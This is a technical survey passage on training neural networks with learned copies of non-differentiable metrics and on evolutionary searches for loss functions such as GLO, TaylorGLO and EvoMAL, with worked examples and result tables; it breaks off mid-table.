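Smoothing a metric by hand requires a formula, and some metrics have no convenient one. PESQ, a standard score for the quality of recorded speech, is a complicated program based on human hearing. Edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one string into another, comes from a search over possible alignments. But researchers can run either metric on as many outputs as they like and record each score. A neural network can then learn to predict the score from the output, and the network has a gradient even though the original metric does not.

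The model then trains on the predicted score as if it were an ordinary loss. Write ŷ for the model's predictions and ℓ̂ for the network that copies the metric. By the chain rule,

gradient of ℓ̂ with respect to θ = (how ℓ̂ changes with ŷ) × (how ŷ changes with θ)

Both factors exist because the copy and the model are differentiable. The method works for any metric a computer can evaluate. Developers of language models do something similar when they train a reward model to predict human judgements.

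In the two-level search, the outer loop compares trained models. When the outer loop instead learns a copy of the metric, it only has to make the two agree, which takes far less computation. This approach therefore assumes that a loss that agrees with the metric will also train models well.

### Copying a metric that depends on a whole batch

Josif Grabocka, Randolf Scholz and Lars Schmidt-Thieme worked out this approach for binary classification in *Learning Surrogate Losses*. Measures such as F1 are not averages of separate scores for each example, so their copy takes in a whole batch of N examples:

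ℓ̂(y, ŷ) = h( (1/N) Σ g(y_i, ŷ_i) )

The small network g turns each example's label and prediction into a list of numbers. The program averages these lists over the batch, so the order of the examples doesn't matter, and a second small network, h, turns the averages into a score. For F1, g could learn to flag true positives, false positives and false negatives. If 40 of 100 examples are true positives, 10 are false positives and 20 are false negatives, the averages are 0.40, 0.10 and 0.20, and h would need to compute 2 × 0.40 / (2 × 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.20) = 0.73.

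The simplest version trains the copy once, on random labels and predictions, and then freezes it. The main version keeps updating the copy while the model trains, repeating two steps 300,000 times:

1. The model takes three gradient steps on the copy, which stays fixed.
2. The copy takes ten gradient steps toward the true metric on the model's current predictions, while the model stays fixed.

Grabocka and colleagues tested seven metrics on nine datasets. The table shows test error rates on six of them.

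| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Copy trained once on random predictions | Copy updated during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A9A (census records) | 15.2% | 21.7% | 15.0% |
| Covertype (forest types) | 21.5% | 34.7% | 22.0% |
| IJCNN (competition data) | 3.6% | 10.5% | 1.6% |
| Santander (bank customers) | 8.4% | 10.8% | 8.6% |
| Skin (pixel colours) | 4.8% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Susy (particle collisions) | 21.5% | 46.0% | 20.5% |

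The updated copy had a lower error rate than cross-entropy on five of the nine datasets, a higher one on three and the same on one. It did better on other metrics, beating two hand-made losses for the area under the ROC curve (AUC) on eight datasets and a cost-weighted loss for F1 on six.

These results support the method only weakly. They include one number per dataset, with no spread across runs, and many of the differences are small. The baselines also used a different learning rate and number of steps, which may explain part of the large gap on Skin.

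The batches were also half positive and half negative, which changes what a copy of F1 learns. A classifier that finds 90% of positives and wrongly flags 1% of negatives has an F1 of 0.94 on such a batch. On the study's credit card fraud data, where about 0.15% of examples are positive, its F1 would be only 0.21. A copy that matches F1 on every batch can therefore still train a classifier towards the wrong balance between missed positives and false alarms.

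### When the model moves away from the copy's training data

The copy trained once on random predictions did much worse on most datasets because a real model's predictions have a different distribution. Training adds to the problem because gradient descent moves the model towards outputs that the copy gives a good score, even where that score is wrong.

In *Learning with Learned Loss Function*, Fu, Liao and Tsao (2019) trained a model to remove noise from speech recordings, using a fixed copy of the speech-quality metric PESQ called Quality-Net. The model scored 0.18 higher on PESQ, which runs from −0.5 to 4.5, than one trained on squared error. But *Boosting Objective Scores of a Speech Enhancement Model by MetricGAN Post-processing* (2020) reports that Quality-Net's gradient is accurate only for the first few training iterations. After that, the predicted quality can rise while the true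 score falls.

*MetricGAN* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2019) therefore retrained the copy alongside the model. In each round, it ran the true metric on newly enhanced speech, updated the copy to predict those scores, and then updated the model. It also limited how sharply the copy's output could change. The table gives averages on test recordings with types of noise absent from the training data. STOI measures intelligibility on a scale from 0 to 1.

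| Training signal | PESQ | STOI |
|---|---|---|
| None (the noisy recordings) | 1.628 | 0.702 |
| Absolute error | 2.033 | 0.753 |
| Policy gradient on PESQ | 2.098 | 0.743 |
| Copy of PESQ | 2.133 | 0.760 |
| Copy of STOI | 2.025 | 0.768 |

Each copy gave the best result on its own metric, as one would expect if its gradient carried real information about that metric. The copy of PESQ also beat the policy gradient, although Fu and colleagues found the policy gradient very sensitive to its settings. In a listening test, the 15 participants significantly preferred speech from the model trained on the PESQ copy to speech from models trained in two standard ways.

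Retraining does not always keep the copy accurate. *FEDS* (Patel and Matas, 2021) updated a copy of edit distance while fine-tuning a system that reads text in photographs, but the copy was still wrong on a large fraction of the training examples. *FEDS* therefore also computed the true edit distance and skipped any example where the copy was off by more than 0.25. Total edit distance improved by an average of 11.2%. However, the filter checks only the copy's values, while the system trains on its gradients, which can be wrong even when the values are close.

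### Right values, wrong slopes

Suppose the metric is an error score that falls steadily as one of the model's outputs, z, rises. The table compares this metric with two possible copies.

| z | True metric | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.67 |

Copy A is off by only 0.01 at each point, and copy B is off by 0.20. But copy A rises between 0 and 0.1, so gradient descent would lower z there and make the true score worse. The same happens between 0.2 and 0.3. Copy B has the right slope, −0.1, throughout. Anyone who chose the copy with the smaller errors would pick the worse one for training.

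Momeni, Uhlich and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Surrogates for Gradient-based Black-box Optimization*, fit the differences between neighbouring points instead of the values. For a point x and a neighbour x′, their loss is

| (ℓ̂(x) − ℓ̂(x′)) − (ℓ(x) − ℓ(x′)) |

This is 0 for copy B and 0.02 for copy A on each neighbouring pair. They tested the idea on simulated physical systems, not on metrics for training networks. On a network of oscillators, 200 optimisation steps reduced the objective to 0.131 with a copy fitted to values and to 0.081 with a copy fitted to differences, where both copies were fitted using the same data. Optimising with the exact gradient reduced it to 0.048.

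A copy that perfectly matched the flat stretches of a metric such as accuracy would be as useless for training as the metric itself. A useful copy has to slope gently across the metric's steps and follow its trend over larger distances. Grabocka and colleagues had to cap the size of their gradients because their copies became very steep where they imitated the steps.

### Copying the ranking instead of the value

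Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Relational Surrogate Loss Learning*, argue that a loss does not need to reproduce the metric's values at all. It needs to rank better predictions ahead of worse ones. Their method, ReLoss, scores many batches of predictions with both the copy and the metric, and trains the copy to put them in the same order. The measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, which for n batches without ties is

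ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1))

where d_i is the difference between a batch's two ranks. Identical orders give 1 and opposite orders give −1. Applied to the four rows of the table above, the formula gives 1 for copy B and 0.6 for copy A. (For metrics where higher is better, the loss should rank batches in the opposite order, so the training pushes ρ toward −1.)

Ranking has no useful gradient either, so Huang and colleagues use a smooth approximation to sorting. They also add a penalty of 10 × (‖∇ℓ̂‖ − 1)², where ∇ℓ̂ is the copy's gradient with respect to the predictions. The order alone does not determine how steep the copy is, so without the penalty the gradients could become extremely large or vanish.

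Unlike the jointly trained copies, ReLoss is fully trained before the model's training begins. Its training data are random predictions and the outputs of networks saved at different stages of ordinary training. Training ReLoss for image classification took half an hour on one graphics processor, and the same frozen loss was then used for three datasets. The table compares ReLoss with the usual loss for each task.

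| Task and metric copied | Rank correlation, usual loss | Rank correlation, ReLoss | Metric, usual loss | Metric, usual loss plus ReLoss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification, accuracy | 95.7% | 98.4% | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Locating body joints, share located correctly | 46.7% | 86.0% | 85.0 | 86.1 |
| Reading comprehension, F1 | 78.7% | 84.6% | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| Translation, BLEU (overlap with a human translation) | 70.1% | 75.7% | 29.2 | 30.1 |

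The metric improved on every task, but a large increase in rank correlation did not bring a comparably large gain in the metric. For body joints, the correlation nearly doubled, but the metric rose by only 1.1 points.

A more direct test compared the same copy network trained to match either the metric's values or its ranking of predictions. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 94.11% with the copy trained on values, 94.57% with the copy trained on ranking, and 94.32% with cross-entropy. The copy trained on values also ranked predictions less reliably than cross-entropy did, with a correlation of 91.7%.

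All the ReLoss results so far come from training on ReLoss and the usual loss together. Models trained on ReLoss alone reached 93.82% on CIFAR-10 and 75.9% on ImageNet, both lower than with cross-entropy, but did slightly better than cross-entropy on CIFAR-100. Huang and colleagues found that these models improved very quickly at first, then slowed down or got worse. They suggest that training gets stuck at predictions the copy scores wrongly. Even with a ranking target, a frozen copy is evidently unreliable far from its training data, and the usual loss helps keep the model away from such regions.

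ReLoss did better on its own when the model was already well trained. When used to fine-tune a text-recognition system, it raised average accuracy from 84.5% to 85.3%. An earlier learned copy of edit distance, from *Learning Surrogates via Deep Embedding* (2020), was trained to match the metric's values and reached 84.8%.

### Predicting the metric from the model's parameters

A copy can also predict the metric from the model's parameters, without using individual predictions. A large network has far too many parameters for this, so *MetricOpt* (Huang, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) freezes a trained network and adds an adapter, a small set of numbers that rescale and shift the signals inside it. For CIFAR-10, the adapter has 128 numbers. The copy, f, takes these numbers and predicts the whole network's metric on validation data.

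To gather examples, this team (separate from the ReLoss group) fine-tunes the adapter many times from random starting points. Each run has 200 steps, and they measure the true metric at about ten of them. A statistical method called a Gaussian process estimates the metric at the steps in between and how uncertain each estimate is. The copy's training then gives less weight to the more uncertain estimates.

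The optimiser then tries small random changes δ to the adapter settings a, favouring the directions of recent cross-entropy gradients. It averages

δ × [f(a + δ) − f(a − δ)]

over the changes and moves the settings the opposite way, toward a lower predicted error. This makes small bumps in the copy less harmful. With copy A from the earlier table, comparing z = 0 with z = 0.2 gives a slope of −0.1, which is correct, although the slope between 0 and 0.1 has the wrong sign.

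On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning with MetricOpt reduced the test error from 7.51% with cross-entropy to 6.63%. As a control, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the same adapter on cross-entropy alone, measured the metric at every step and kept the best version. This reduced the error to 7.19%, so extra fine-tuning and selection account for about a third of the gain. Measuring the metric on training images instead of validation images barely changed the result, so the improvement does not come mainly from the additional validation data.

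The gains were larger on metrics that differ more from cross-entropy. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall, rose from 84.6% to 95.7%. A hand-designed loss for that metric reached 94.2%, and combining it with MetricOpt gave 96.6%. On an object detection benchmark, average precision rose from 74.2% to 77.8%.

MetricOpt also scored better than the method from *Learning Surrogate Losses* in five of six comparisons on tabular data. On A9A, for example, its error rate was 13.7%, against 15.0% for the older method. But the older method's figures are identical to those in *Learning Surrogate Losses*, which split the data differently, so the comparison was not controlled.

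A good hand-made loss, where one exists, may still work better than a learned one. *Neural Network Training and Non-Differentiable Objective Functions* (2023), a thesis on learned and hand-made surrogates, reports that a hand-made loss for recall in image search performed substantially better than a learned method whose description fits MetricOpt.

### Building known rules into the copy

Some metrics obey rules that a differentiable copy can be built to follow. Models trained on squared error tend to produce blurred rainfall maps, so Quarenghi, Cotsakis and Beucler (2026), in *Emulating Non-Differentiable Metrics via Knowledge-Guided Learning*, want a loss that also reflects the shapes of storms. Their Minkowski image loss marks the pixels where rain exceeds each of several thresholds, then compares their area, perimeter and number of separate patches with those on the true map.

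They trained a neural copy of these measures and built the geometry into it. It calculates the areas from a running total, so a higher threshold can never give a larger area. It calculates the perimeter P from the area A as

P = √(4πA) × (1 + r)

where r is an output that cannot be negative. The square root is the perimeter of a circle, the shortest possible boundary for that area. An area of 100 square kilometres, for example, needs a perimeter of at least 35.4 kilometres. An ordinary copy predicted impossibly short perimeters for 7.8% of maps, and the constrained copy never did. The constrained copy also explained 99% of the variation in the true measures, compared with 95% for the ordinary one.

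Quarenghi and colleagues then tested whether the copy responded to small changes. They made a synthetic map with several storms and varied the strength of one. The true area, perimeter and patch count jumped as the storm crossed the threshold, but the copy's predictions did not change at all. They attribute this to the copy's strict limit on steepness, probably combined with a step that sums over the whole map. Although its values were very accurate on real maps, this copy had almost no slope where one was needed, whereas Copy A in the earlier table had slopes that were too erratic.

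The effect was visible when they trained a model to turn coarse rainfall maps into detailed ones:

| Training loss | Error in storm shapes (Minkowski loss) | Error in the amount of detail at each scale |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 3.21 | 2.88 |
| Squared error plus learned copy | 3.25 | 1.78 |
| Squared error plus hand-smoothed measures | 2.74 | 1.37 |

The learned copy did not improve the shape measures it was trained to predict. The hand-smoothed version did better on both measures, even though it predicts the patch count badly because it calculates the number of patches minus the number of holes. Even with the hand-smoothed version, the maps looked too smooth.

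The training also reduced the copy's weight when its prediction for the true map was inaccurate. This safeguard protects against large errors in the predicted value, but it would not detect a copy that is accurate on the true map and unresponsive to changes in the model's output.

### Using a stand-in only to tune the loss

*AlignedHPO* (Karpukhin and Savchenko, 2026) trains the model on a standard loss with adjustable settings and uses a stand-in for the metric only to adjust those settings. The stand-in is a hand-smoothed AUC, which replaces each comparison between a positive and a negative example with a sigmoid, much as Smooth-AP does for ranks. A learned copy of the metric could be used instead.

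At each update, the method calculates v, the gradient of the stand-in's loss on validation data with respect to the model's parameters. It also needs to know how the training gradient would change if each loss setting rose slightly. With these changes as the columns of a matrix G, the update to the settings w is

w ← w + η Gᵀv

where η is a learning rate. A setting goes up if raising it would turn the model's next step toward a better validation score. The program can compute Gᵀv without building the very large matrix G.

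They tested this on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which the most common class has 100 times as many training images as the rarest, and the validation and test sets are balanced. The adjustable loss was focal loss, a form of cross-entropy that gives less weight to examples the model already classifies confidently. It had two settings per class, or only 20 for CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose from 71.3% with cross-entropy to 74.8% on CIFAR-10, and from 39.9% to as much as 42.0% on CIFAR-100. Implicit differentiation, a slower way to tune the same settings with the same stand-in, reached 74.5% and 40.5%.

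With so few settings, the model has much less freedom to exploit errors in the stand-in than a model trained on a copy directly. But the only baselines that did not tune the loss were cross-entropy and a focal loss with a fixed exponent. The imbalance between training classes was known, so correcting the probabilities after training would have been an obvious comparison that needed little compute, but Karpukhin and Savchenko did not report it.

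The results on face recognition were mixed. They tuned a standard face-recognition loss separately for each of three test collections, using pairs of photographs from that collection. Accuracy on one collection, which compares frontal and profile views, rose from 87.3% to 89.3%. On the other two, the original settings did better than any tuned version, including the one tuned for that collection. One possible reason they give is that the stand-in approximated AUC while the test measured accuracy.

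## The case for finding losses by evolution and other trial-based search

A learned approximation of a metric can have accurate values and still have the wrong slope. Trial-based search avoids this because it trains a network on each candidate loss and needs only the network's score on the real metric. The search uses that score, called the candidate's fitness, to decide which candidates to keep and modify. The metric can therefore be accuracy, F1 or any program that returns a number.

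Each trial costs a training run, so most of the research has gone into making the trials shorter or fewer.

### Growing a formula as a tree

Genetic programming evolves formulas by keeping the better ones, recombining them and making random changes. *Improved Training Speed, Accuracy, and Data Utilization Through Loss Function Optimization* (Gonzalez and Miikkulainen, 2019) applied it to loss functions in a system called Genetic Loss-function Optimization (GLO).

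GLO stores each formula as a tree. The branches end in the true label t (1 for the right class and 0 for the others), the predicted probability p, or the numbers 1 and −1. The other nodes are addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, logarithm, square and square root. The tree for t × log(p), for example, has a multiplication node at the top, with t on one branch and log(p) on the other. The program applies the formula to each of the n classes, adds up the results and multiplies the total by −1/n. With t × log(p), this gives cross-entropy divided by n.

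The search has five steps:

1. Create 80 small random trees.
2. Train a network on each one for 2,000 steps, a tenth of a full run, and measure its accuracy on validation data. A tree that lacks t or p, or whose training produces invalid numbers, gets a fitness of zero.
3. Copy the six best trees into the next generation. Draw parents for the rest at random, with better chances for fitter trees.
4. Recombine most pairs of parents by cutting each tree at a random node and swapping the branches. If the parents are t × log(p) and p² − t, swapping log(p) with p² gives t × p² and log(p) − t.
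5. Mutate the new trees. Each node has a small chance of turning into another operator, a leaf or a new branch. Then return to step 2.

GLO also keeps a record of every score, so it does not need to train a network again when the same tree reappears.

### The Baikal loss and the tuning of its coefficients

Gonzalez and Miikkulainen ran GLO on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. A single run produced a loss that they named Baikal, because its graph resembles the bed of Lake Baikal:

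L = −(1/n) Σ (log p_i − t_i / p_i)

Since t is zero for every wrong class, this equals 1/p for the true class minus the sum of log p over all classes, all divided by n. The 1/p term falls as the true class becomes more probable, but the logarithms raise the loss when any class, including a wrong one, gets a probability close to zero. The loss is lowest when the true class has a probability of 1/√n, which is 0.71 with two classes and 0.32 with ten. With ten classes, each wrong class then gets about 0.08, so the right label still has the highest score.

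The table shows the two-class case.

| Probability of the true class | Cross-entropy | Baikal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.30 | 6.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.71 | 0.34 | 1.49 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 2.81 |

One loss function assigns a higher loss to a correct answer given with 99% confidence than to a prediction of 50%. Few people would have tried such a function, but Gonzalez and Miikkulainen suggest that it helps by discouraging overconfidence.

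GLO's trees contain only whole numbers, which makes it hard for them to balance one term against another. GLO therefore attaches a coefficient to each node of the best tree and tunes the coefficients with CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), a standard way to search over lists of numbers without a gradient. CMA-ES keeps a cloud of plausible lists, with a centre m, an overall width σ and a covariance matrix C that sets the cloud's shape. In each generation, it draws a set of candidates

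φ_k = m + σ z_k, where z_k is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance C

and ranks them by the accuracy of the networks they train. It moves m to a weighted average of the best candidates and stretches the cloud in the directions where they lay. It also widens the cloud when successive moves point the same way and narrows it when they cancel out. Suppose m is (1, 1) and the two best candidates are (1.3, 1.4) and (1.6, 1.5). The centre moves up in both coordinates, and the cloud grows longer along the diagonal, so the next candidates tend to raise or lower both numbers together.

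Baikal's tuned version has six coefficients, but they combine into two that matter:

L = (1/n) Σ (4.95 t_i / p_i − 2.69 log p_i) + a constant

The ratio between the two coefficients moves the two-class minimum from 0.71 to 0.77. Their overall size acts like a higher learning rate.

Gonzalez and Miikkulainen then trained ten new networks with each loss for the full 20,000 steps. Mean test accuracy was 0.9899 with cross-entropy, 0.9933 with Baikal and 0.9947 with tuned Baikal, or about 101, 67 and 53 mistakes on the 10,000 test images. The comparison needed new networks and separate test images because the highest of thousands of noisy validation scores is partly luck. But all three losses used the same learning rate, so larger weight updates may explain some of the gain.

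### A fixed polynomial instead of a tree

GLO needed a lot of computation. Its inventors later calculated that the search took 11,120 shortened runs, about as much training as 1,100 full runs. (That count assumes 100 trees per generation, while the original paper gives 80.) Many of these runs yielded little useful information, because changing one node of a tree can alter the function completely or make it invalid.

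Gonzalez and Miikkulainen (2020), in *Optimizing Loss Functions Through Multivariate Taylor Polynomial Parameterization*, therefore fixed the form of the loss in advance. Their method, TaylorGLO, uses a third-order polynomial with eight adjustable numbers:

L = −(1/n) Σ [φ₂u + φ₃u²/2 + φ₄u³/6 + φ₅vu + φ₆vu²/2 + φ₇v²u/2]

where u = p_i − φ₁ and v = t_i − φ₀. The full polynomial has four more terms, but they do not involve the prediction, so they cannot affect the gradient.

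CMA-ES can search these eight numbers directly. The loss is always smooth, never divides by zero, and changes only slightly when a coefficient changes slightly. No training run in the MNIST search became unstable. After 448 shortened runs, TaylorGLO had found a loss that reached a test accuracy of 0.9951, which means it classified about four more images in 10,000 correctly than tuned Baikal.

The fixed form also rules out many useful functions. Since labels are 0 or 1, the polynomial amounts to two cubic curves in p, one for the true class and one for the others. Cross-entropy and Baikal are not in this family, because their slopes grow without limit as the probability of the true class approaches zero, while a polynomial's slope stays bounded. The polynomial's gradient through the softmax therefore fades on examples where the network is confidently wrong, as it does with expected accuracy.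 Large coefficients can delay this but not prevent it.

The table shows some of the results, as mean test accuracy over ten networks.

| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | TaylorGLO |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 76.4% | 79.0% |
| CIFAR-10, AllCNN-C | 89.7% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10, PreResNet-20 | 91.5% | 91.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet 16-8 | 95.3% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet 28-5 | 95.6% | 95.5% |
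| House numbers, Wide ResNet 16-8 | 96.0% | 96.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the gains are large for the weaker networks and close to zero for the strongest. Even the large gains may be partly due to poorly tuned baselines. With tuned training settings, Raymond and colleagues reached 92.4% accuracy with AllCNN-C using ordinary cross-entropy, almost as high as TaylorGLO reached with its learned loss.

*Regularized Evolutionary Population-Based Training* (2020) evolves the same eight numbers while a population of networks trains, so the loss can change along the way.

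### Rejecting bad candidates before training

Other researchers kept the freedom of trees and looked for cheap ways to discard bad ones. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Function Discovery for Object Detection via Convergence-Simulation Driven Search*, worked on object detection, where a network draws boxes around objects and names them. Random search turned up only one acceptable classification loss in about 100,000 formulas, and each trial took half an hour. Their system, CSE-Autoloss, puts every candidate through a series of checks:

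- The formula must not produce invalid numbers.
- A classification loss must fall steadily as the score of the right class rises, and its slope must approach zero at very high scores. A loss for box positions must rise as the box moves away from the true one.
- A detector trained on just one image per category must do at least about as well as the best loss of the previous generation did on the same images.

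The search trains a detector on the full dataset, for a single pass, only with losses that survive the mathematical checks and the one-image test. In the search for a classification loss, the checks cut the number of these training runs from 5,000 to 700, and the one-image test cut it to 50. The search took 26 hours on a server with eight graphics processors, while plain evolution took about 500 hours to find an equally good loss.

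The winning classification loss was

L = −(1 + sin w) log p

where w is the overlap between the predicted box and the true one, from 0 to 1. This is cross-entropy with a weight between 1 and 1.84, so that well-placed boxes count for more. Together with an evolved loss for box positions, it raised average precision on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, from 37.4% to 38.5%. On a stronger detector, the gain was 0.2 points. The search had started from a cross-entropy that Liu and colleagues had already weighted by w, so evolution made a small edit to a human design.

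The checks save time by relying on assumptions about what a good loss looks like. Baikal would have failed them because it rises again when the score for the correct class is high.

Li, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *AutoLoss-Zero*, use a check that assumes less. They take an untrained network's predictions on five training examples and treat the predictions themselves as adjustable numbers. Gradient descent then changes these numbers to minimise the candidate loss, with no network involved. The candidate's score is

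g = average of (metric after the changes − metric before them)

and the search rejects any candidate whose g is below a threshold. Suppose a prediction gives the true class a probability of 0.3 and the only other class 0.7. Cross-entropy would push the 0.3 toward 1, and Baikal would push it to 0.71. Both make the answer correct, so both pass. A loss that pushed it toward 0 would fail. The reasoning is that a loss that cannot improve the metric when it controls the predictions directly is unlikely to do so through the weights of a network. One graphics processor can check 500 to 1,000 candidates a minute.

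Li and colleagues also check for formulas that look different but train networks in the same way, such as log p and log p + 1. They calculate the length of each loss's gradient on the same five examples. If two losses' gradient lengths agree to two significant digits on all five, they reuse the first loss's fitness for the second instead of running a trial. A loss and its negative would also match, because their gradients have the same length, but the rejection test will normally have removed one of them.

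The table shows how many candidates the search could get through in 48 hours on object detection.

| Version of the search | Candidates in 48 hours |
|---|---|
| Plain evolution | about 300 |
| With the rejection test | about 210,000 |
| With the gradient comparison as well | about 320,000 |
| Also stopping training as soon as invalid numbers appear | about 1,500,000 |

AutoLoss-Zero starts from random formulas and still roughly matches the best human designs. For object detection it reached an average precision of 38.1%, against 37.3% for the standard losses and 38.5% for CSE-Autoloss. Li and colleagues also searched for losses for semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel of an image. A common metric for this task is mean IoU, which is the overlap between the predicted and true areas of a class divided by their combined area, averaged over classes. The evolved loss scored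 80.7, against 78.7 for cross-entropy and 79.8 for the best hand-made loss.

The same experiments also show the danger of optimising a metric as it stands. Boundary F1 measures only how well the outlines of the predicted areas match the true ones. A loss evolved for this metric raised it from 65.3 to 79.8, but mean IoU fell from 78.7 to 6.0. The network had apparently learned to trace outlines while mislabelling most of the area inside them. A loss found by a rival search method had the same effect.

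### Evolving the form and tuning the coefficients together

CSE-Autoloss and AutoLoss-Zero omitted the coefficient tuning that had improved Baikal. Raymond and colleagues restored this step in EvoMAL (Evolved Model-Agnostic Loss), which evolves 25 trees for 50 generations. EvoMAL tunes each new tree's coefficients with a gradient method that needs far less computation than CMA-ES. The tree's fitness is then the error rate of a network trained with it for 500 steps.

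EvoMAL wastes fewer trials than GLO. In early generations, more than half of the trees lacked either the label or the prediction. GLO gave such trees a fitness of zero, whereas EvoMAL repairs them by inserting the missing parts. It uses safe versions of operators that can fail, such as a/√(1 + b²) for a/b. It also uses both of AutoLoss-Zero's checks, and only about a quarter of each generation needs a trial.

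The table shows error rates when the search and the final training used the same task and network. Each figure is an average over five runs. The "evolution only" column leaves out the coefficient tuning.

| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | TaylorGLO | Evolution only | EvoMAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 2.03% | 1.37% | 1.15% | 1.00% |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 15.44% | 14.99% | 15.06% | 14.37% |
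| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 6.58% | 5.46% | 8.18% | 5.28% |
| CIFAR-10, PreResNet | 6.61% | 6.60% | 6.58% | 6.55% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 5.48% | 4.93% | 4.89% | 4.84% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 22.93% | 23.47% | 33.82% | 22.76% |
| CIFAR-100, PyramidNet | 25.27% | 30.64% | 27.47% | 26.64% |
| House numbers, Wide ResNet | 3.40% | 3.43% | 3.40% | 3.29% |

EvoMAL had a lower error rate than cross-entropy on 12 of the study's 13 classification tasks, though several of the differences are smaller than the spread between runs. The exception was PyramidNet on CIFAR-100, where every learned loss did worse than cross-entropy. Results were also mixed for predicting quantities. The squared error on house prices fell from 0.233 to 0.172 for California but rose from 0.130 to 0.131 for Boston.

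Searching freely over formulas helped little unless the coefficients were also tuned. Evolution alone beat TaylorGLO's fixed polynomial on only seven of the 13 tasks. On CIFAR-100 with Wide ResNet, the error rate from evolution alone varied by about 14 points from run to run. With tuned coefficients, the evolved formulas beat the polynomial on 12 tasks, but the tuning took most of the computing time. For ResNet-18, the whole search took 54 hours on one graphics processor, compared with nine for TaylorGLO and one for evolution alone.

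### Whether a short trial predicts a full one

These searches rely on brief trials, often with small networks or reduced images, and on the assumption that the losses that do best in these trials will also do best in full training. Morgan and Hougen (2024) tested this assumption in *Neural Loss Function Evolution for Large-Scale Image Classifier Convolutional Neural Networks*. They evolved losses using small networks trained for 8,000 steps, then used the best 30 to train a 20-million-parameter network for 64,000 steps.

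The two rankings of the losses had a Kendall correlation of only 0.18, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The short trial and the full run agreed on which loss was better in about 59% of pairs. All 30 losses had already done well, so this was a harder test than separating good losses from terrible ones, but a search has to make these finer distinctions in its later generations.

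Morgan and Hougen then tried 18 combinations of network and image size for the short trial. The best was the large network itself on small images, with a correlation of 0.51, which means agreement on about 75% of pairs. That figure is probably an overestimate because it is the highest of 18, and they found no pattern in which combinations worked. Using that trial, their search found three losses with higher mean test accuracy than cross-entropy in most of their experiments.

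Longer trials do not guarantee a good loss either. Akhmedova and Körber (2024), in *Next Generation Loss Function for Image Classification*, gave each candidate loss 35 to 50 passes through the training data. They ran five searches, each with a different fitness measure, and tested the best loss from each on seven image collections with two networks. Only one of the five had a higher average accuracy than cross-entropy, by 2.1% in relative terms. Most of that gain came from two collections, where accuracy rose by 7.1% and 5.0%. On CIFAR-10 it rose by 0.1%. Another of the five was 27% worse than cross-entropy on average. Akhmedova and Körber report that the successful loss also improved results in larger tests, including ImageNet. But they chose it after seeing how all five had done, so its average overstates what a single new search would probably find.

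### Adjusting the loss while the network trains

Evolution needs many training runs because each run yields only one score. A single run can yield many scores if the search changes the loss during training and measures the metric after each change. *Addressing the Loss-Metric Mismatch with Adaptive Loss Alignment* does this with reinforcement learning instead of evolution.

The loss is a variant of cross-entropy with a weight for every pair of classes. A positive weight for cats and dogs encourages the network to give "dog" some probability when the answer is "cat", and a negative weight penalises that confusion. A small second network, the controller, adjusts these weights. Every 200 training steps, it uses how often the classifier confuses each pair on validation data to raise or lower that pair's weight by 0.1 or leave it unchanged. After the classifier has trained for another 200 steps,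 the controller receives a reward of +1 if the validation metric has improved and −1 if it has got worse. The policy gradient makes rewarded adjustments more likely.

By default, ten classifiers train in parallel and share one controller. On CIFAR-10, this setup reduced the test error of a 32-layer network from 7.51% to 6.79%, and of a stronger network from 3.54% to 3.01%. With a single classifier, the 32-layer network's error was 6.85%, so the other nine contributed little. Random weights raised the error to 8.23%, which suggests that the controller had learned something useful.

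The method did even better on a metric less similar to cross-entropy. When the reward was the area under the precision-recall curve, that area rose from 84.6% to 94.9%, close to what MetricOpt later achieved.

The reward covers only the next 200 steps, so the controller could favour changes that help at first but hurt later. Rewarding it over longer periods made little difference in these experiments. The method also produces no finished formula for the loss. The loss depends on the controller and the state of training, so another team has to run the controller to reuse the result.

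### Choosing the next loss from models already trained

Streeter gets more out of each trial by using its result to calculate the next loss. The loss must be a weighted sum of components chosen in advance. For example, take cross-entropy plus λ times the sum of the squared network weights, a common way to discourage overfitting, and suppose three models already exist:

| Model | Cross-entropy on training data | Sum of squared weights | Validation error |
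|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 9 | 14% |
| B | 0.20 | 4 | 10% |
| C | 0.50 | 1 | 15% |

Model B has the lowest validation error, so the new loss should rank it first. B has a lower loss than A if λ is above 0.02, and a lower loss than C if λ is below 0.10. Within that range, the algorithm picks the value that makes the losses most nearly proportional to the validation errors, which is about 0.045. The losses for A, B and C are then 0.51, 0.38 and 0.55. The algorithm trains a new model with this loss, adds the model to the table and repeats the calculation.

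Streeter tested the method on four image collections by retraining the last layer of a pretrained network, with four adjustable weights in the loss. After ten training runs, the method had the lowest test error on all four collections. On one, the error was 12.9%, against 16.0% for random search and 18.0% for Bayesian optimisation, a standard tuning method. On another, it did better after two runs than either alternative after 500.

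Part of this advantage came from the gradient of cross-entropy on validation data. An earlier version without this gradient still beat random search on all four collections, with an error of 14.2% on the first.

### The price of a free search

The methods differ widely in how much of the loss they can change and in what they spend on the search.

| Method | What the search can change | Reported effort |
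|---|---|---|
| GLO | Any formula from seven operators, then its coefficients | 11,120 shortened runs |
| CSE-Autoloss | The structure of a hand-made formula | 65 one-pass runs, about 34 hours on eight processors |
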